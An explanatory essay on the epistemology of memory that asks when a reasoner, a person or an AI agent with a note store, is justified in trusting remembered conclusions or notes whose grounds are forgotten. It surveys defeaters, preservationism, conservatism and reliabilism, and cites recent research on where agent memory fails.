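# When a reasoner can trust its own memories and notes

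## What does it mean to rely on one's own records?

People rarely work out again what they concluded last month. They remember the conclusion or read it in their notes, and go on from there. Epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and reasonable belief, has a branch that studies this dependence on the past, called the epistemology of memory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* describes it as dealing with knowledge and justification over time, while nearly every other branch looks at what someone believes at a given moment. Psychologists study the same dependence in people, and computer scientists now study it in AI agents that keep files of notes.

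An engineer finds the line "valve B sticks above 60 °C" in her own notebook but no longer remembers why she wrote it. She may have seen the valve jam during a test, copied the figure from a supplier's sheet, heard it from a colleague, or guessed. She now has to decide whether to send water at 70 °C through the valve, and testing the valve would take all morning. If she believes the line and reroutes the water, she relies on a record, which is something a reasoner stored earlier and can consult later. A record kept outside the head, like this one, is a note.

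### Memories, notes and memory stores

Psychologists distinguish episodic memory, which represents events that happened to the person remembering, from semantic memory, which holds facts from any source. To use the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, you can remember that Plato taught Aristotle, but you cannot remember Plato teaching Aristotle, because you were not there. A memory about your own life can also be semantic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) describes someone who visited the CN Tower as a child but remembers that he did only because his parents told him later.

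The engineer could have either kind of memory. If she remembers standing at the rig, unable to turn the handle, she recalls both the conclusion that valve B sticks and some of her grounds for it. If she remembers only that the valve sticks, she is in nearly the same position as when she reads the conclusion in her notebook.

Relying on a note is not quite the same as relying on a memory, though. She can find the note after forgetting the whole matter, and other people can read it or change it. Paper also holds its marks in a way that brains do not, so a notebook fits Plato's picture of memory as a wax tablet, or Augustine's as a storehouse, better than memory does. Most psychologists gave up that picture during the twentieth century, on evidence that remembering partly rebuilds its content. Philosophers still dispute whether reading one's own note is more like remembering or more like being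 told something by another person.

AI agents depend on notes more heavily than the engineer does. A language model takes in text and produces text, and it carries nothing over from one session to the next unless some other program supplies it. An agent is a program that lets such a model act, for instance by editing files or searching the web. To give the agent a past, its builders have the model write text, save that text outside the model, and later put some of it back into the model's input. The saved collection is the agent's memory store. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of such systems, condenses the arrangement into two formulas, given here without their time indices:

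- action: *a* = π(*x*, R(*M*, *x*), *g*)
- new store: *M*′ = U(*M*, *x*, *a*, *o*, *r*)

Here *x* is the present input, *M* the store, R the operation that selects records from it, *g* the agent's goals and π the model's way of choosing what to do. U then updates the store using the input, the action, the feedback *o* from the environment and any reward *r*. U may add, summarise, merge and delete lines. The two formulas form a loop, since what the agent reads affects what it does, which in turn affects what it writes. Du warns that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps.

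In practice, the model and its storage exchange plain text through an application. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the documentation for a memory feature of its Claude models, gives a customer-service example. The model first outputs a request to list the memory directory, and the application returns the file names. The model then requests a file of service guidelines, and the application returns its contents, including an instruction to address customers by their first name. Those contents become part of the text the model uses to compose its reply. Because the model cannot access the storage directly, it relies on the application to report what the file contains. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the notes are ordinary text files that the user can open and edit. The program loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever limit comes first, at the start of every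 conversation, and the model opens more detailed files when it needs them. The program also marks these notes with the time of writing, which gives part of their provenance (where a record came from, who wrote it and on what grounds) but not the grounds for what they say.

The contrast between events and facts also appears in agents' memory stores. In one of Du's examples, the entries "the user corrected the date format" on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February may become the single entry "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY". An agent that later reads only that single entry is in much the same position as the engineer with her line about the valve.

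### Where a record can go wrong

Between the engineer's first thought about valve B and her decision today lie five stages, and trust can fail at each of them.

| Stage | Error that belongs to it | In the valve case |
|---|---|---|
| Original judgment | The reasoner draws a false or ill-founded conclusion | She blamed the heat, but grit had jammed the valve |
| Writing | The words leave out or distort the conclusion | She meant valve D, or omitted "when the line is dry" |
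| Storage | The record changes when it should not, or stays the same while the world changes | Damp turns an 80 into a 60; a colleague alters the line; a fitter replaces the valve and nobody corrects the notebook |
| Retrieval | The reasoner finds the wrong record or misses the right one | She finds this page and misses a later one that withdraws it |
| Reading | The reasoner misunderstands the record, ignores it or gives it the wrong weight | She takes a hunch for a test result |

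Researchers can tell these stages apart quite clearly in AI agents, because software can log every step. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) divide the work of an agent's memory into writing, updating, retrieving and answering. They call a stage faulty when its input contains a needed fact and its output does not. They examined 467 wrong answers from a small model on a set of long conversations with pictures. For each answer, they replaced each stage's output in turn with a correct version and checked whether the answer became correct. Of the 394 failures they traced this way, 34% came from retrieving, 18% from writing, 10% from updating and the remaining 38% from answering. All of these errors showed up only in the answer. In one case, a record labelled a photograph of a wallflower as frangipani, and when asked for pictures of frangipani, the agent cited that record as its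 evidence.

Their chain starts from what the conversation contains, so it doesn't cover mistakes in the original judgment. If the user was wrong about the flower, a perfect memory system would preserve the mistake.

The shares of errors that arise in writing, retrieving and using records vary considerably between systems and tasks. *Beyond Downstream QA* (2026) reports that the system it tested failed to capture 58% of the relevant claims at the easiest level of difficulty and 88% at the hardest, so much of the trouble arose when the system wrote its records. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), by contrast, 61–62% of errors across three memory systems came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. This does not flatly contradict Jiang and colleagues, because they attribute a bad answer to the writing stage if the record was badly written, while *MemSyco-Bench* checks only whether retrieval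 succeeded and whether the answer was right. Differences in the strength of memory systems may explain part of the variation. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) found that stronger systems more often retrieved the evidence and then failed to use it, although missed retrieval remained the largest category even for them. It also found that some long values came out cut short or with wrong characters.

Faulty records are also hard to spot because they usually look like sound ones. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that overwrote a stored fact about a user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking. The resulting entry was well formed, and nothing flagged the error. The paper calls such failures silent. The engineer likewise cannot tell from her line alone whether she tested the valve for a week or made the figure up, because the words would be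 the same.

### Knowledge, justification and defeaters

Does she know, then, that valve B sticks? According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is generally accepted that a person knows something when it is true, she believes it, she has justification for believing it, and it is no accident that her justification leads her to a truth. Justification is what makes a belief reasonable to hold, whether or not the belief is true.

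The fourth condition addresses a problem that Edmund Gettier raised in 1963. Suppose the engineer did run a careful test, but someone had swapped the tags, and the valve she watched jam was really valve D. Valve B happens to stick above 60 °C as well. Her belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but she got it right by luck, so most philosophers would say she doesn't know it.

A belief can also lose its justification. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) opens with a bowl labelled "sugar" that contains salt, as someone discovers at the first sip of coffee. The drinker was reasonable to believe the label until that sip. The taste is a defeater, a reason that removes or weakens a belief's justification. John Pollock distinguished two kinds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*. A rebutting defeater is a reason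 to think the belief false, as when the engineer heats valve B to 75 °C and it turns freely. An undercutting defeater undermines the support for the belief but leaves open whether it is true. In the standard example, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, a factory visitor sees red-looking widgets and then learns that red lamps are shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but their appearance is no longer good evidence that they are.

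For the engineer, an undercutting defeater would be the discovery that her thermometer read fifteen degrees too low that spring. This kind is often more serious for someone who relies on records, because the bad thermometer discredits every temperature she wrote down that season, while the free-turning valve discredits only one line. A defeater can itself be defeated. If she then finds a slip showing that she recalibrated the thermometer the day before the test, she regains her justification. A defeater can also be partial, leaving her with less reason to believe than she had before.

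Michael Bergmann adds the no-reason defeater, which seems to fit her situation. It arises when someone realises that she has no reason for a belief that needs one. A belief about the temperature at which a valve sticks does need a reason, so whether she has this defeater depends on whether the note itself counts as one.

All of these are reasons that the engineer has. Facts she doesn't know about can also matter, but in a different way. If the thermometer was faulty and she has no inkling of it, her belief may be reasonable and still fall short of knowledge. Philosophers disagree about how far such facts can undermine knowledge. Gilbert Harman imagined a man who correctly believes that his friend is in Italy, but whose mail contains unopened letters from the friend, sent as a hoax, with a San Francisco postmark. Some philosophers think the man doesn't know where his friend is, because this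 misleading evidence is so close at hand. A notebook can contain similar unread evidence, since a correction (or a mistaken correction) may appear three pages later.

Many philosophers hold that remembering that something is so is a way of knowing it. It sounds odd, for example, to say that Sally remembers she has visited Rhode Island but does not know that she has. On this view, if valve B never stuck, the engineer only seems to remember that it sticks. Critics reply with the case of someone whose friends, as a prank, give him convincing reasons to doubt that Plato taught Aristotle. They argue that he has lost his justification but still remembers. The dispute has little bearing on justification, because someone who only seems to remember also needs to know whether to trust the apparent memory. The problem does not arise for notes, since a notebook can contain false sentences.

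### Does only the mental life count?

Suppose two engineers have identical mental lives. Each opens a notebook, reads the line about valve B in what looks like her own handwriting, and has the same vague sense of having been careful. The first engineer's notebook is unaltered and nearly every line in it is true, but a prankster has rewritten half of the second engineer's notebook.

Internalists hold that the two women are equally justified, because on their view justification depends only on what is internal to the thinker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* gives two standard readings of "internal". It can mean the thinker's whole mental life, or only what the thinker can reach by reflection. If the engineer's mind still holds a trace of having been feverish on the day of the test, but she cannot recall it however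 hard she tries, that trace counts as internal only on the first reading.

Externalists deny that factors internal to the reasoner alone determine whether a belief is justified. The best-known version of externalism is process reliabilism, which says, very roughly, that a belief's justification depends on how reliable the process that forms or keeps it is. A reliabilist can say that only the first engineer is justified, because believing what is in the first notebook mostly leads to truths and believing what is in the second does not.

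Internalists object that the second engineer did nothing wrong, since she believed as responsibly as the first. Externalists often answer that this excuses her belief but does not justify it. Laurence BonJour defended internalism with the opposite kind of case. Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no reason to think so. One day he finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour took it to be obvious that this belief is unjustified, however reliable its source. Amia Srinivasan's counterexample makes this seem less obvious. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, leaves a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist. She cannot name anything he did, but she has picked up subtle cues from him. Srinivasan holds that Nour's belief is justified and that she knows it is true. An engineer who is sure about valve B, and was once in a position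 to be sure, but can no longer give a reason, resembles Nour at least as much as Norman.

Internalists and externalists disagree less about defeaters than these cases suggest. Many externalists add a condition that the believer must not have reason to think her belief was formed unreliably, so both sides can agree that the second engineer should stop relying on the notebook once she hears about the prankster. They still disagree about her position before she hears. They also disagree about the past, because internalists usually count only the thinker's present mental life. On that view, what the engineer had in mind when she wrote the line can support her belief today only through something still in her mind.

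## How can a remembered conclusion stay justified once its reasons are forgotten?

Suppose the engineer has lost her notebook. She remembers that valve B sticks above 60 °C but not how she found out. Most people are in the same position with much of what they know, such as their friends' names and the number of Punic Wars. They once had reasons for these beliefs and have forgotten the reasons but kept the beliefs. Philosophers disagree about what could keep such beliefs justified.

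### Three problems

Alvin Goldman, the founder of process reliabilism, gave a now-standard example. Sally read about the health benefits of broccoli in the science section of the *New York Times* and reasonably came to believe in them. A year later she still believes broccoli is good for her, but she has forgotten the article and has come across nothing else on the subject. Her belief still seems justified. The problem of forgotten evidence is to explain how it could be, now that her evidence is gone. She may have acquired another justification since, or she may somehow have kept the original one after losing the evidence that provided it.

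A second problem, the problem of stored beliefs, concerns beliefs that people hold without thinking about them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a belief to a song that is saved on a computer but not playing. While the engineer orders lunch, she still believes that valve B sticks, along with thousands of other things about chemistry, her childhood and the Indian Ocean. The problem is to explain what justifies these beliefs when almost nothing in her conscious mind bears on them.

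Stored beliefs and forgotten evidence often go together, but either can occur alone. If the engineer can still describe her whole valve test when asked, her belief is stored but she has forgotten none of her evidence. In the encyclopedia's example of the reverse case, someone tired and distracted at a party hears that a guest comes from Santa Fe, believes it, and immediately forgets that the guest told him. He is still thinking about the belief, and is slightly puzzled to find that he has it.

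Forgetting can also remove a reason for doubt, a problem known as forgotten defeat. Goldman imagined a second Sally, who read about broccoli in the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid, and has also forgotten her source. Her belief was badly formed, and she no longer has any way to tell. In another version, the belief is well formed at first. You see boxes in the basement in the morning, and your spouse then tells you that the children have taken them all outside to build a fort. By evening you have forgotten the remark and still believe that the boxes are in the basement. The forgetting has to be complete, because someone who remembers that she had a reason to doubt still has one, even if she can't recall what it was.

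Most philosophers agree that people are often justified in cases of forgotten evidence and stored belief, and try to explain why. They disagree about whether people are justified in cases of forgotten defeat, so some may count a theory's answer there in its favor and others against it.

### Does the past count directly?

On a time-slice theory, what someone is justified in believing now depends directly only on how things are now. The engineer's valve test can matter today only through what it left behind, such as a memory of standing at the rig. On a historical theory, the past can matter directly, so the quality of her test could make a difference even if only the belief remains.

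This division is separate from the one between internalists and externalists, since an internalist can hold that only a person's mental life matters and still count yesterday's mental life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* gives two main arguments for time-slice theories. These theories are simpler, because they explain present justification by present facts alone. And if two people now have all the same beliefs, experiences and apparent memories, it can seem that they must be equally justified, whatever their pasts.

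Supporters of historical theories reply that a belief's origin plainly seems relevant to whether it is justified. Even if the two Sallys are exactly alike today, Goldman judges that only the one who read the *New York Times* is justified. David Annis added that young children's present minds may be too simple to contain a justification for everything they have reasonably learned. Supporters also argue that an early mistake in a long piece of reasoning seems to leave the conclusion unjustified, even after the reasoner has forgotten making it.

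### Seeming to remember as evidence

Richard Feldman and Earl Conee defend evidentialism, the view that a belief is justified when it fits the evidence the person has. They count only evidence the person has now, so they need to find some that Sally still has. Other facts she remembers about food might help a little. McGrath (2007), in *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, argues that evidence of this kind is usually much too thin. He is very sure that there were three Punic Wars, and he can tell a rough story about them, but nothing in the story strongly supports there being exactly three. He has just read the forecast, which gives him better evidence of the same sort that it will rain later in the week, yet it is reasonable for him to be surer about the wars.

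Conee and Feldman argue that Sally has evidence besides related facts. She has reason to think that she usually forms beliefs on good grounds and that her memory is fairly accurate, so the fact that she holds her belief about broccoli is some evidence that she once had good grounds for it. This is close to the diary model, which treats remembering as evidence of what one used to think. McGrath objects that this view requires too much, because a small child can reasonably rely on her memory of where the biscuits are without having any beliefs about its accuracy.

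John Pollock's proposal avoids that difficulty by basing justification on the experience of seeming to remember. When something looks red to you, you have a reason to believe it is red without first needing a theory of your eyesight. In the same way, Pollock held, a person who seems to remember something has prima facie justification for believing it, which is good enough unless a defeater turns up. Conee and Feldman accept this too. Some philosophers explain the experience's power to justify belief by how it feels. Berit Brogaard points to its persistence, since a memory can keep seeming true despite evidence against it.

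This proposal easily accounts for the *New York Times* reader. When she thinks of broccoli, she seems to remember that it is healthy, and she has no reason to doubt it. Her original justification came from the article, but this seeming memory gives her a new one as soon as she needs it.

McGrath doubts that people have the experience of seeming to remember often enough for it to justify all their memory beliefs. Someone can use a remembered fact in the middle of a chain of thought without any feeling of remembering it. He also thinks that seeming to remember is less like seeing than it first appears. Seeing a man involves an apparent presentation of a man in front of you, but seeming to remember that Hannibal was a Carthaginian involves no such presentation. Sight is also limited to certain sorts of objects and properties, whereas one can seem to remember anything, including that an equation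 has two solutions. These points count against the claim that every justified memory belief gets its justification from an experience. They are weaker objections to the more modest claim that seeming to remember is evidence when it happens.

Stored beliefs are harder for this account to explain, because by definition nobody is recollecting them. Conee and Feldman, like several other philosophers, therefore extend the account to include dispositions to recollect. The engineer ordering lunch would recall the fact about valve B if someone mentioned it, and on this view that disposition already justifies her belief.

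Goldman raises an objection, which McGrath takes up, to the view that a disposition to have the experience of remembering something can justify believing it. Suppose someone has forgotten his childhood telephone number but would say "Why yes!" at once if you read it out to him. He had the disposition all along, yet before you read the number out he was surely not justified in believing that it was his. Conee and Feldman's own formulation is narrower than the one this objection attacks. They speak of a disposition to recall something *as known*, which people have towards what they have learned and not forgotten. That seems to exclude the telephone number, but it depends heavily on the difference between forgetting something and merely needing a prompt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defenders of such dispositions still have to say exactly which ones justify which beliefs.

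Another way to defend the account is to say that stored beliefs are justified only in a secondary sense, because their owner would be justified in the full sense if she attended to them. McGrath tests this with a photograph. His wife shows him a picture of one of their identical twin sons, and he says, "That's a great picture of Thomas with the mountains in the background." He cannot tell pictures of the twins apart. He recognises Thomas only because he knows that he took Thomas, and not the brother, to the mountains, and he isn't thinking about the trip as he speaks. If his belief about the trip had only a secondary kind of justification, it is hard to see how it could give his belief about the picture the full kind. (There is also a more drastic way out. Matthew Frise, who has written widely on these problems, argues that on a leading theory of belief human memory does not store beliefs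 at all, in which case there is nothing to explain.)

As for forgotten defeat, both of Goldman's Sallys now seem to remember that broccoli is healthy, and neither recalls any reason to doubt it. If seeming to remember justifies one Sally's belief, it also justifies the other's.

### Conservatism about belief

According to epistemic conservatism, already believing something gives a person some reason to keep believing it. She can keep the belief without new support as long as she has no reason to drop it. Gilbert Harman, McGrath and Ted Poston have defended versions of this idea. The theory is historical, because past beliefs directly affect what is reasonable now, but internalists can also accept it, because past beliefs are mental.

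The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* reports that some supporters of conservatism hope to use it against scepticism as well as to explain memory. McGrath, however, argues that conservatism survives criticism only in a qualified form, as a principle closely tied to memory, and that in this form it loses its power against scepticism.

Conservatism handles memory cases easily, because it lets a person keep a belief until she has reason to give it up. Sally believed that broccoli is good for her and has found nothing to suggest otherwise, so she may continue to believe it. The engineer ordering lunch believed a moment ago that the valve sticks, and that earlier belief supports her present one even if she isn't thinking about it. In cases of forgotten defeat, the person also has no remaining reason to stop believing. McGrath applies the slogan "innocent until proven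 guilty" to memory beliefs that do not rest on other beliefs.

Critics reply that the theory counts the same support twice. Suppose the engineer justifiably believes that valve B sticks, and now also recalls it. The recollection supports her belief, and according to conservatism so does the fact that she already held it. She should then be better justified than she was before she recalled it. But recalling a belief repeatedly surely should not keep adding to its support.

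McGrath answers that a belief with two justifying causes need not be more justified than it would be with one. The engineer's belief is overdetermined, like a lamp wired to two batteries that stays lit if either one fails but need not burn brighter for having both. Her past belief and her present recollection both go back to the same original judgment, so they don't add up as independent sources normally do, such as two strangers who separately report the same jammed valve. Poston avoids the double count by holding that past belief supports present belief only when the person has no evidence for or against it. If a recollection counts as evidence, it provides the support instead of the past belief.

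In a variant of the objection, someone keeps her original evidence as well as her belief. McGrath suggests that having both may leave her degree of justification unchanged but make it harder to defeat.

### Reliabilism and the two theses called preservationism

Process reliabilism needs a special rule for memory, because even a perfect memory produces false beliefs when it starts with false ones. Goldman therefore requires only that memory be conditionally reliable, meaning that it mostly produces true beliefs when it starts with true ones. If a justified belief goes into such a process, the resulting belief is also justified.

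The *New York Times* reader's belief was justified when she formed it, and ordinary memory has preserved it, so it remains justified after she has forgotten the article, even while she is thinking about broccoli or asleep. The *National Enquirer* reader's belief was unjustified when she formed it, so Goldman's rule does not apply to it. The rule leaves open whether her belief is justified in some other way, because it gives only one way for a belief to be justified. Most reliabilists are still happy that the rule doesn't justify her belief, since they think the belief is unjustified.

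Reliabilism and conservatism have little in common, but each of them leads to preservationism. That name unfortunately covers more than one claim. Frise (2017), in *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*, separates them and keeps the name for just one:

- *Preservationism.* If someone formed a justified belief at one time and keeps it in memory until a later time, the belief is prima facie justified at the later time.
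- *Anti-generativism.* Whatever justification someone has through memory, she originally acquired all of it from sources other than memory.

Preservationism is the view that memory can preserve justification, and anti-generativism is the view that memory cannot create it. A person can hold either view without the other. Michael Huemer, for example, accepts that memory preserves the justification of beliefs that had it, but also holds that seeming to remember something can justify believing it, even if one never believed it before. McGrath uses "preservationism" for a stronger thesis, which adds that a belief that started out unjustified stays unjustified, other things being equal. He rejects the stronger thesis because of that addition, but his own conservatism implies preservationism in Frise's sense.

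Conservatism implies preservationism, the view that a justified belief keeps some justification for as long as memory retains it. According to conservatism, anyone who believed something a moment ago has some justification for continuing to believe it. That includes anyone who believed it justifiably, and the same reasoning applies at each later moment while she keeps the belief. Reliabilists derive preservationism from the premises that memory is conditionally reliable and that a conditionally reliable process passes on the justification of the beliefs it receives. Goldman finds preservationism more obvious than reliabilism and uses it as a premise in arguing for reliabilism.

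Preservationism by itself accounts for both the *New York Times* reader and the engineer at lunch, since their beliefs were justified at first and memory has kept them. It gives no justification to the *National Enquirer* reader's belief, which had none to begin with. The principle seems to explain a lot for something so simple, and Frise wrote in 2017 that it had gone unchallenged for over forty years.

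Preservationism depends on memory keeping beliefs much as they were. Remembering partly rebuilds a belief's content, so the recalled belief may often differ from the original, and preservationism does not explain what would justify the new content. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that preservationists could explain how a belief can survive such changes, or find something other than memory that preserves it, though either might require a new theory of belief.

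### A twin without a past

Frise tests historical theories with a thought experiment. Smith formed a justified belief some weeks ago and has since forgotten all his evidence for it. At noon today a second man comes into existence with exactly Smith's experiences, beliefs and dispositions. The second man's apparent memories are all misleading, since nothing he seems to remember happened to him. Frise asks whether he is justified in holding the belief he shares with Smith.

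Preservationism implies that Smith is justified and implies nothing about his twin. If the preservationist adds that the twin is not justified, two people with exactly the same minds differ in justification. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, though some externalists do accept it. Frise replies that many reliabilists have adjusted their theories to avoid results like this. He also changes the story to make the result harder to accept. Suppose that a benevolent demon made the twin by methods that mostly produce true beliefs about the past. The twin's beliefs then come from a reliable source that happened to fail, and he has no past in which he could have made a mistake.

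If the preservationist says instead that the twin is justified, she needs another principle to explain why. Frise asks why that principle would not also explain Smith's justification. Conee and Feldman's appeal to dispositions explains why both men are justified, since both are disposed to recall the same things as known. On their account, preservationism is not needed to explain either case.

Huemer has suggested that if a stored belief must once have been in a person's conscious mind, then a man who has only just come into existence has no stored beliefs to justify. Frise answers that memory alters what it stores, so people must often hold stored beliefs whose content they have never consciously considered. Anyone who gives this answer has to abandon part of the simple picture of memory on which preservationism relies, which Frise is content to do.

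The twin is an even harder case for conservatism. At noon he has no earlier beliefs to support his present ones. A moment later, the beliefs he held at noon support the ones he has now. So conservatism can explain his justification just after noon but not at noon, though nothing in his mind has changed.

The case doesn't show that preservationism is false. The thesis describes one way in which a belief can be justified, and a man with no past may be justified in some other way. But the case does make it less likely that one simple principle can solve the problems of memory on its own. It is also less persuasive to readers who find nothing odd in the idea that two identical minds could differ in how justified their beliefs are.

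### How much justification is left?

Preservationism as stated leaves open how much justification memory preserves. David Owens thinks that a preserved belief stays at least as well justified as it was at first, but Huemer argues that its justification declines over time because each day brings more chances for memory to go wrong.

It's not obvious that the passage of time itself lowers justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who start out mentally alike and end up mentally alike again, but one takes an hour to change and the other a year. If time itself lowered justification, the slower one would end up less justified, which is hard to believe. Laurence BonJour and Thomas Kelly give a different reason for expecting a decline. If the engineer once had overwhelming evidence about valve B, with a dozen tests and a signed report, and has forgotten all of it,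 she ought to be at least somewhat less sure. Goldman replies with a weaker preservationism, in which memory keeps some justification but not necessarily all of it. Frise objects that if justification drops below the level needed for knowledge, preservationism no longer explains how people know so much of what they have stored.

Frise also argues that preservationism gives strange results when someone tries to remember and fails. He describes three men who were mentally alike until noon. Each formed the same justified belief in the past and has kept it. At noon someone asks each of them about it:

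- The first recalls the answer at once, and vividly.
- The second recalls it only dimly.
- The third draws a blank, without even the feeling that the answer is on the tip of his tongue.

Frise argues that the man with the dim memory is less justified than the man with the vivid one. People are much surer of things that come to mind easily, and psychologists have found that ease of recall is generally a reliable basis for confidence. If ease of recall should not affect confidence, people would be irrational on a very large scale. But if drawing a blank does not count against a belief, the third man, who tries to remember and fails, keeps all his preserved justification. He would then be as well justified as the man who remembers vividly, and better justified than the man who remembers dimly.

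A preservationist could say that the vivid memory adds justification, so the first man is more justified than the third. Frise objects that someone whose belief fell just short of knowledge could then gain knowledge merely by recalling that belief. Many preservationists would also reject this reply, since they hold that memory never adds to the justification it preserves. A preservationist could instead say that dim recall partially defeats the second man's justification, because it gives him some reason to doubt his memory. But a complete blank should give at least as much reason for doubt.

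The preservationist's remaining option is to admit that drawing a blank counts against the belief. This seems natural and removes the strange result, but her view is then no longer independent of its rival. According to Frise, the most plausible explanation of why a blank counts is that a justified memory belief requires a disposition to recall, and the failure gives some reason to think that disposition is missing. A preservationist who accepts this has added Conee and Feldman's disposition to her own theory, and must explain what her further claims about the past contribute.

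### "Garbage in, garbage out"?

Preservationists and evidentialists can agree on whether the *New York Times* reader's belief is justified and disagree only about why, but they can agree less easily on whether the *National Enquirer* reader's belief is justified.

Alexander Jackson summed up one side as "garbage in, garbage out". If a belief was unjustified when it entered memory, nothing memory does will improve it. Goldman and Thomas Senor agree, and Senor finds it absurd that someone could make a belief justified just by holding on to it. Fabrice Teroni allows that the *National Enquirer* reader seems to remember that broccoli is healthy, and that this explains why she is inclined to think so, but he denies that it explains why she would be *justified* in thinking so. Senor also argues from symmetry that if losing good evidence does not lower justification, losing a reason for doubt should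 not raise it.

McGrath's main example on the other side is a false belief about Hannibal. Your six-year-old son once told you that Hannibal fought in the Third Punic War, and you believed him despite having good reason to doubt him. You have since forgotten where you heard it, and the belief now seems to you just like the rest of the history you know. If you dropped it but kept the belief that there were three Punic Wars, you could give no reason for treating the two differently. McGrath concludes that it is rational for you to keep the belief, even though it was not rational to form it.

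Feldman treats this as a choice among attitudes. When you have forgotten what your spouse said about the boxes, you can believe that they are in the basement, disbelieve it or suspend judgment. You still vividly recall seeing them there and now have no evidence against that memory, so believing is the only attitude you have a reason to take.

The usual objection is that you are blameless for keeping the belief, but not rational. Someone who has never learned why the gambler's fallacy is a fallacy may do his best and still reason badly when he bets on red after a long run of black. Perhaps you too are doing your best and still being irrational. McGrath answers that which beliefs it is rational to keep depends on what you now have to work with, and that by this standard the Hannibal belief is as good as most of your historical knowledge. He adds that even if you were only blameless, that would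 need explaining, and the belief's bad origin cannot explain it.

A critic can also say that the belief still rests on the child's word, which has always been a poor basis for it. McGrath doubts that the belief still rests on the child's word, because you have long forgotten what the child said and it no longer helps sustain your belief.

Jennifer Lackey rejects Senor's argument from symmetry, since losing evidence and losing a defeater may affect justification differently. Like Conee and Feldman, she also thinks the forgetful believer can have a positive reason for her belief. A person who knows that she is generally careful has reason to trust a belief of unknown origin, even if she formed that particular belief carelessly. This seems right, but it doesn't help someone who knows that she gets half her opinions from tabloids.

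McGrath's *The justification of memory beliefs* separates historical justification from justification to retain a belief, which these debates usually don't keep apart. This distinction eases much of the conflict. The *National Enquirer* reader lacks historical justification because her belief has a bad history, but she may well be justified in retaining it because she has no reason to drop it now. Goldman's judgment about her is most convincing as a judgment about the belief's history, and McGrath's judgment about Hannibal is most convincing as one about whether to keep the belief. The distinction explains why both judgments can seem right, though it doesn't settle which kind of justification the plain word "justified" should refer to. McGrath agrees that the Hannibal belief is not knowledge, because it is false and was formed unreliably.

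### Can memory create justification?

Those who say "garbage in, garbage out" usually rely on anti-generativism, the view that memory cannot give a belief justification it lacked. Generativists hold that it sometimes can. In Lackey's example, Clifford drives along a freeway with his mind on other things. When his friend Phoebe later asks whether construction there has begun, he recalls seeing the work and forms the belief that it has. He had no such belief during the drive, so memory cannot have preserved one. Lackey concludes that his new, justified belief comes from memory.

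Sven Bernecker replies that having good reason to believe something differs from believing it for that reason. Clifford had good reason to believe there was construction as soon as he saw it, though he formed no belief then. Memory later let him use that reason but did not create it. A similar reply applies when someone forgets a reason for doubt but still has good evidence. Suppose a colleague wrongly tells the engineer that her thermometer was faulty, and she later forgets the remark but still remembers her test. Her belief is justified again. Senor says that memory has added no support here, because she had her original support all along and has only forgotten the reason to doubt it.

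A stronger case for generativism would need to show that memory provides a new reason. Kourken Michaelian argues from psychology that it does. If remembering reliably rebuilds its content, then people sometimes come to believe things they never took in, and reliabilists should count those beliefs as justified. Jordi Fernández argues that even an ordinary memory of an event has new content, because it represents its own origin in an earlier perception, which the perception itself could not have done.

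Bernecker and Thomas Grundmann argue that forgetting *part* of a belief can improve it. Suppose the engineer carelessly concluded that valve B sticks at exactly 63 °C on damp mornings, and now remembers only that it sticks when hot. The simpler belief is more likely to be true because it can be true in more ways. If memory tends to lose unreliable details and keep a reliable core, then a reliabilist should say that her remaining belief is justified even though her original one was not. The argument depends on which details she forgets. If she forgot the condition "when the line is dry" from a correct note about the valve, her simpler belief would be less likely to be true.

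Frise draws a more surprising conclusion from reliabilism, that memory can justify a belief that had no justification before. Suppose someone formed a belief badly and has kept it in memory. She now independently reconstructs the event, and would believe the same thing on the basis of that reconstruction. If such reconstruction is reliable, reliabilism implies that her belief is now justified, though she has learned nothing new. A belief's history then matters less under reliabilism than reliabilists tend to suppose. If her case also counts as forgotten defeat, reliabilists can no longer hold that a badly formed belief always remains unjustified when remembered. But the case requires two routes to the same belief, and the *National Enquirer* reader, as Goldman describes her, has only one.

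Several philosophers have proposed compromises. Teroni suggests that memory for events may create justification, while memory for facts only preserves it. Huemer and Senor allow that memory might justify a new belief, but not that storing an unjustified belief could make it justified. On this view, Clifford could gain justification from his memory of the drive, but the *National Enquirer* reader could not gain any by keeping her opinion about broccoli for a year.

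### The verdicts side by side

The verdicts below concern prima facie justification and assume that no other evidence is available.

| Theory | Forgotten evidence | Stored belief | Forgotten defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeming to remember justifies | Justified while the person seems to remember | Needs a disposition to recall | Justified while the person seems to remember |
| Epistemic conservatism | Justified | Justified if held a moment ago | Justified |
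| Process reliabilism | Justified if memory is conditionally reliable | Justified on the same condition | Not justified by preservation; perhaps justified by reliable reconstruction |
| Preservationism | Justified if the belief began justified | Justified if the belief began justified | No verdict if the belief began unjustified |

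## Is reading one's own note like remembering, or like being told by someone else?

Suppose the engineer finds her notebook years later, when she has forgotten everything about valve B, including that she ever thought it stuck. She reads the line and believes it. This is like remembering, because she regains a conclusion she once reached, but it is also like being told by a colleague who once tested the valve, because she has only a sentence to rely on.

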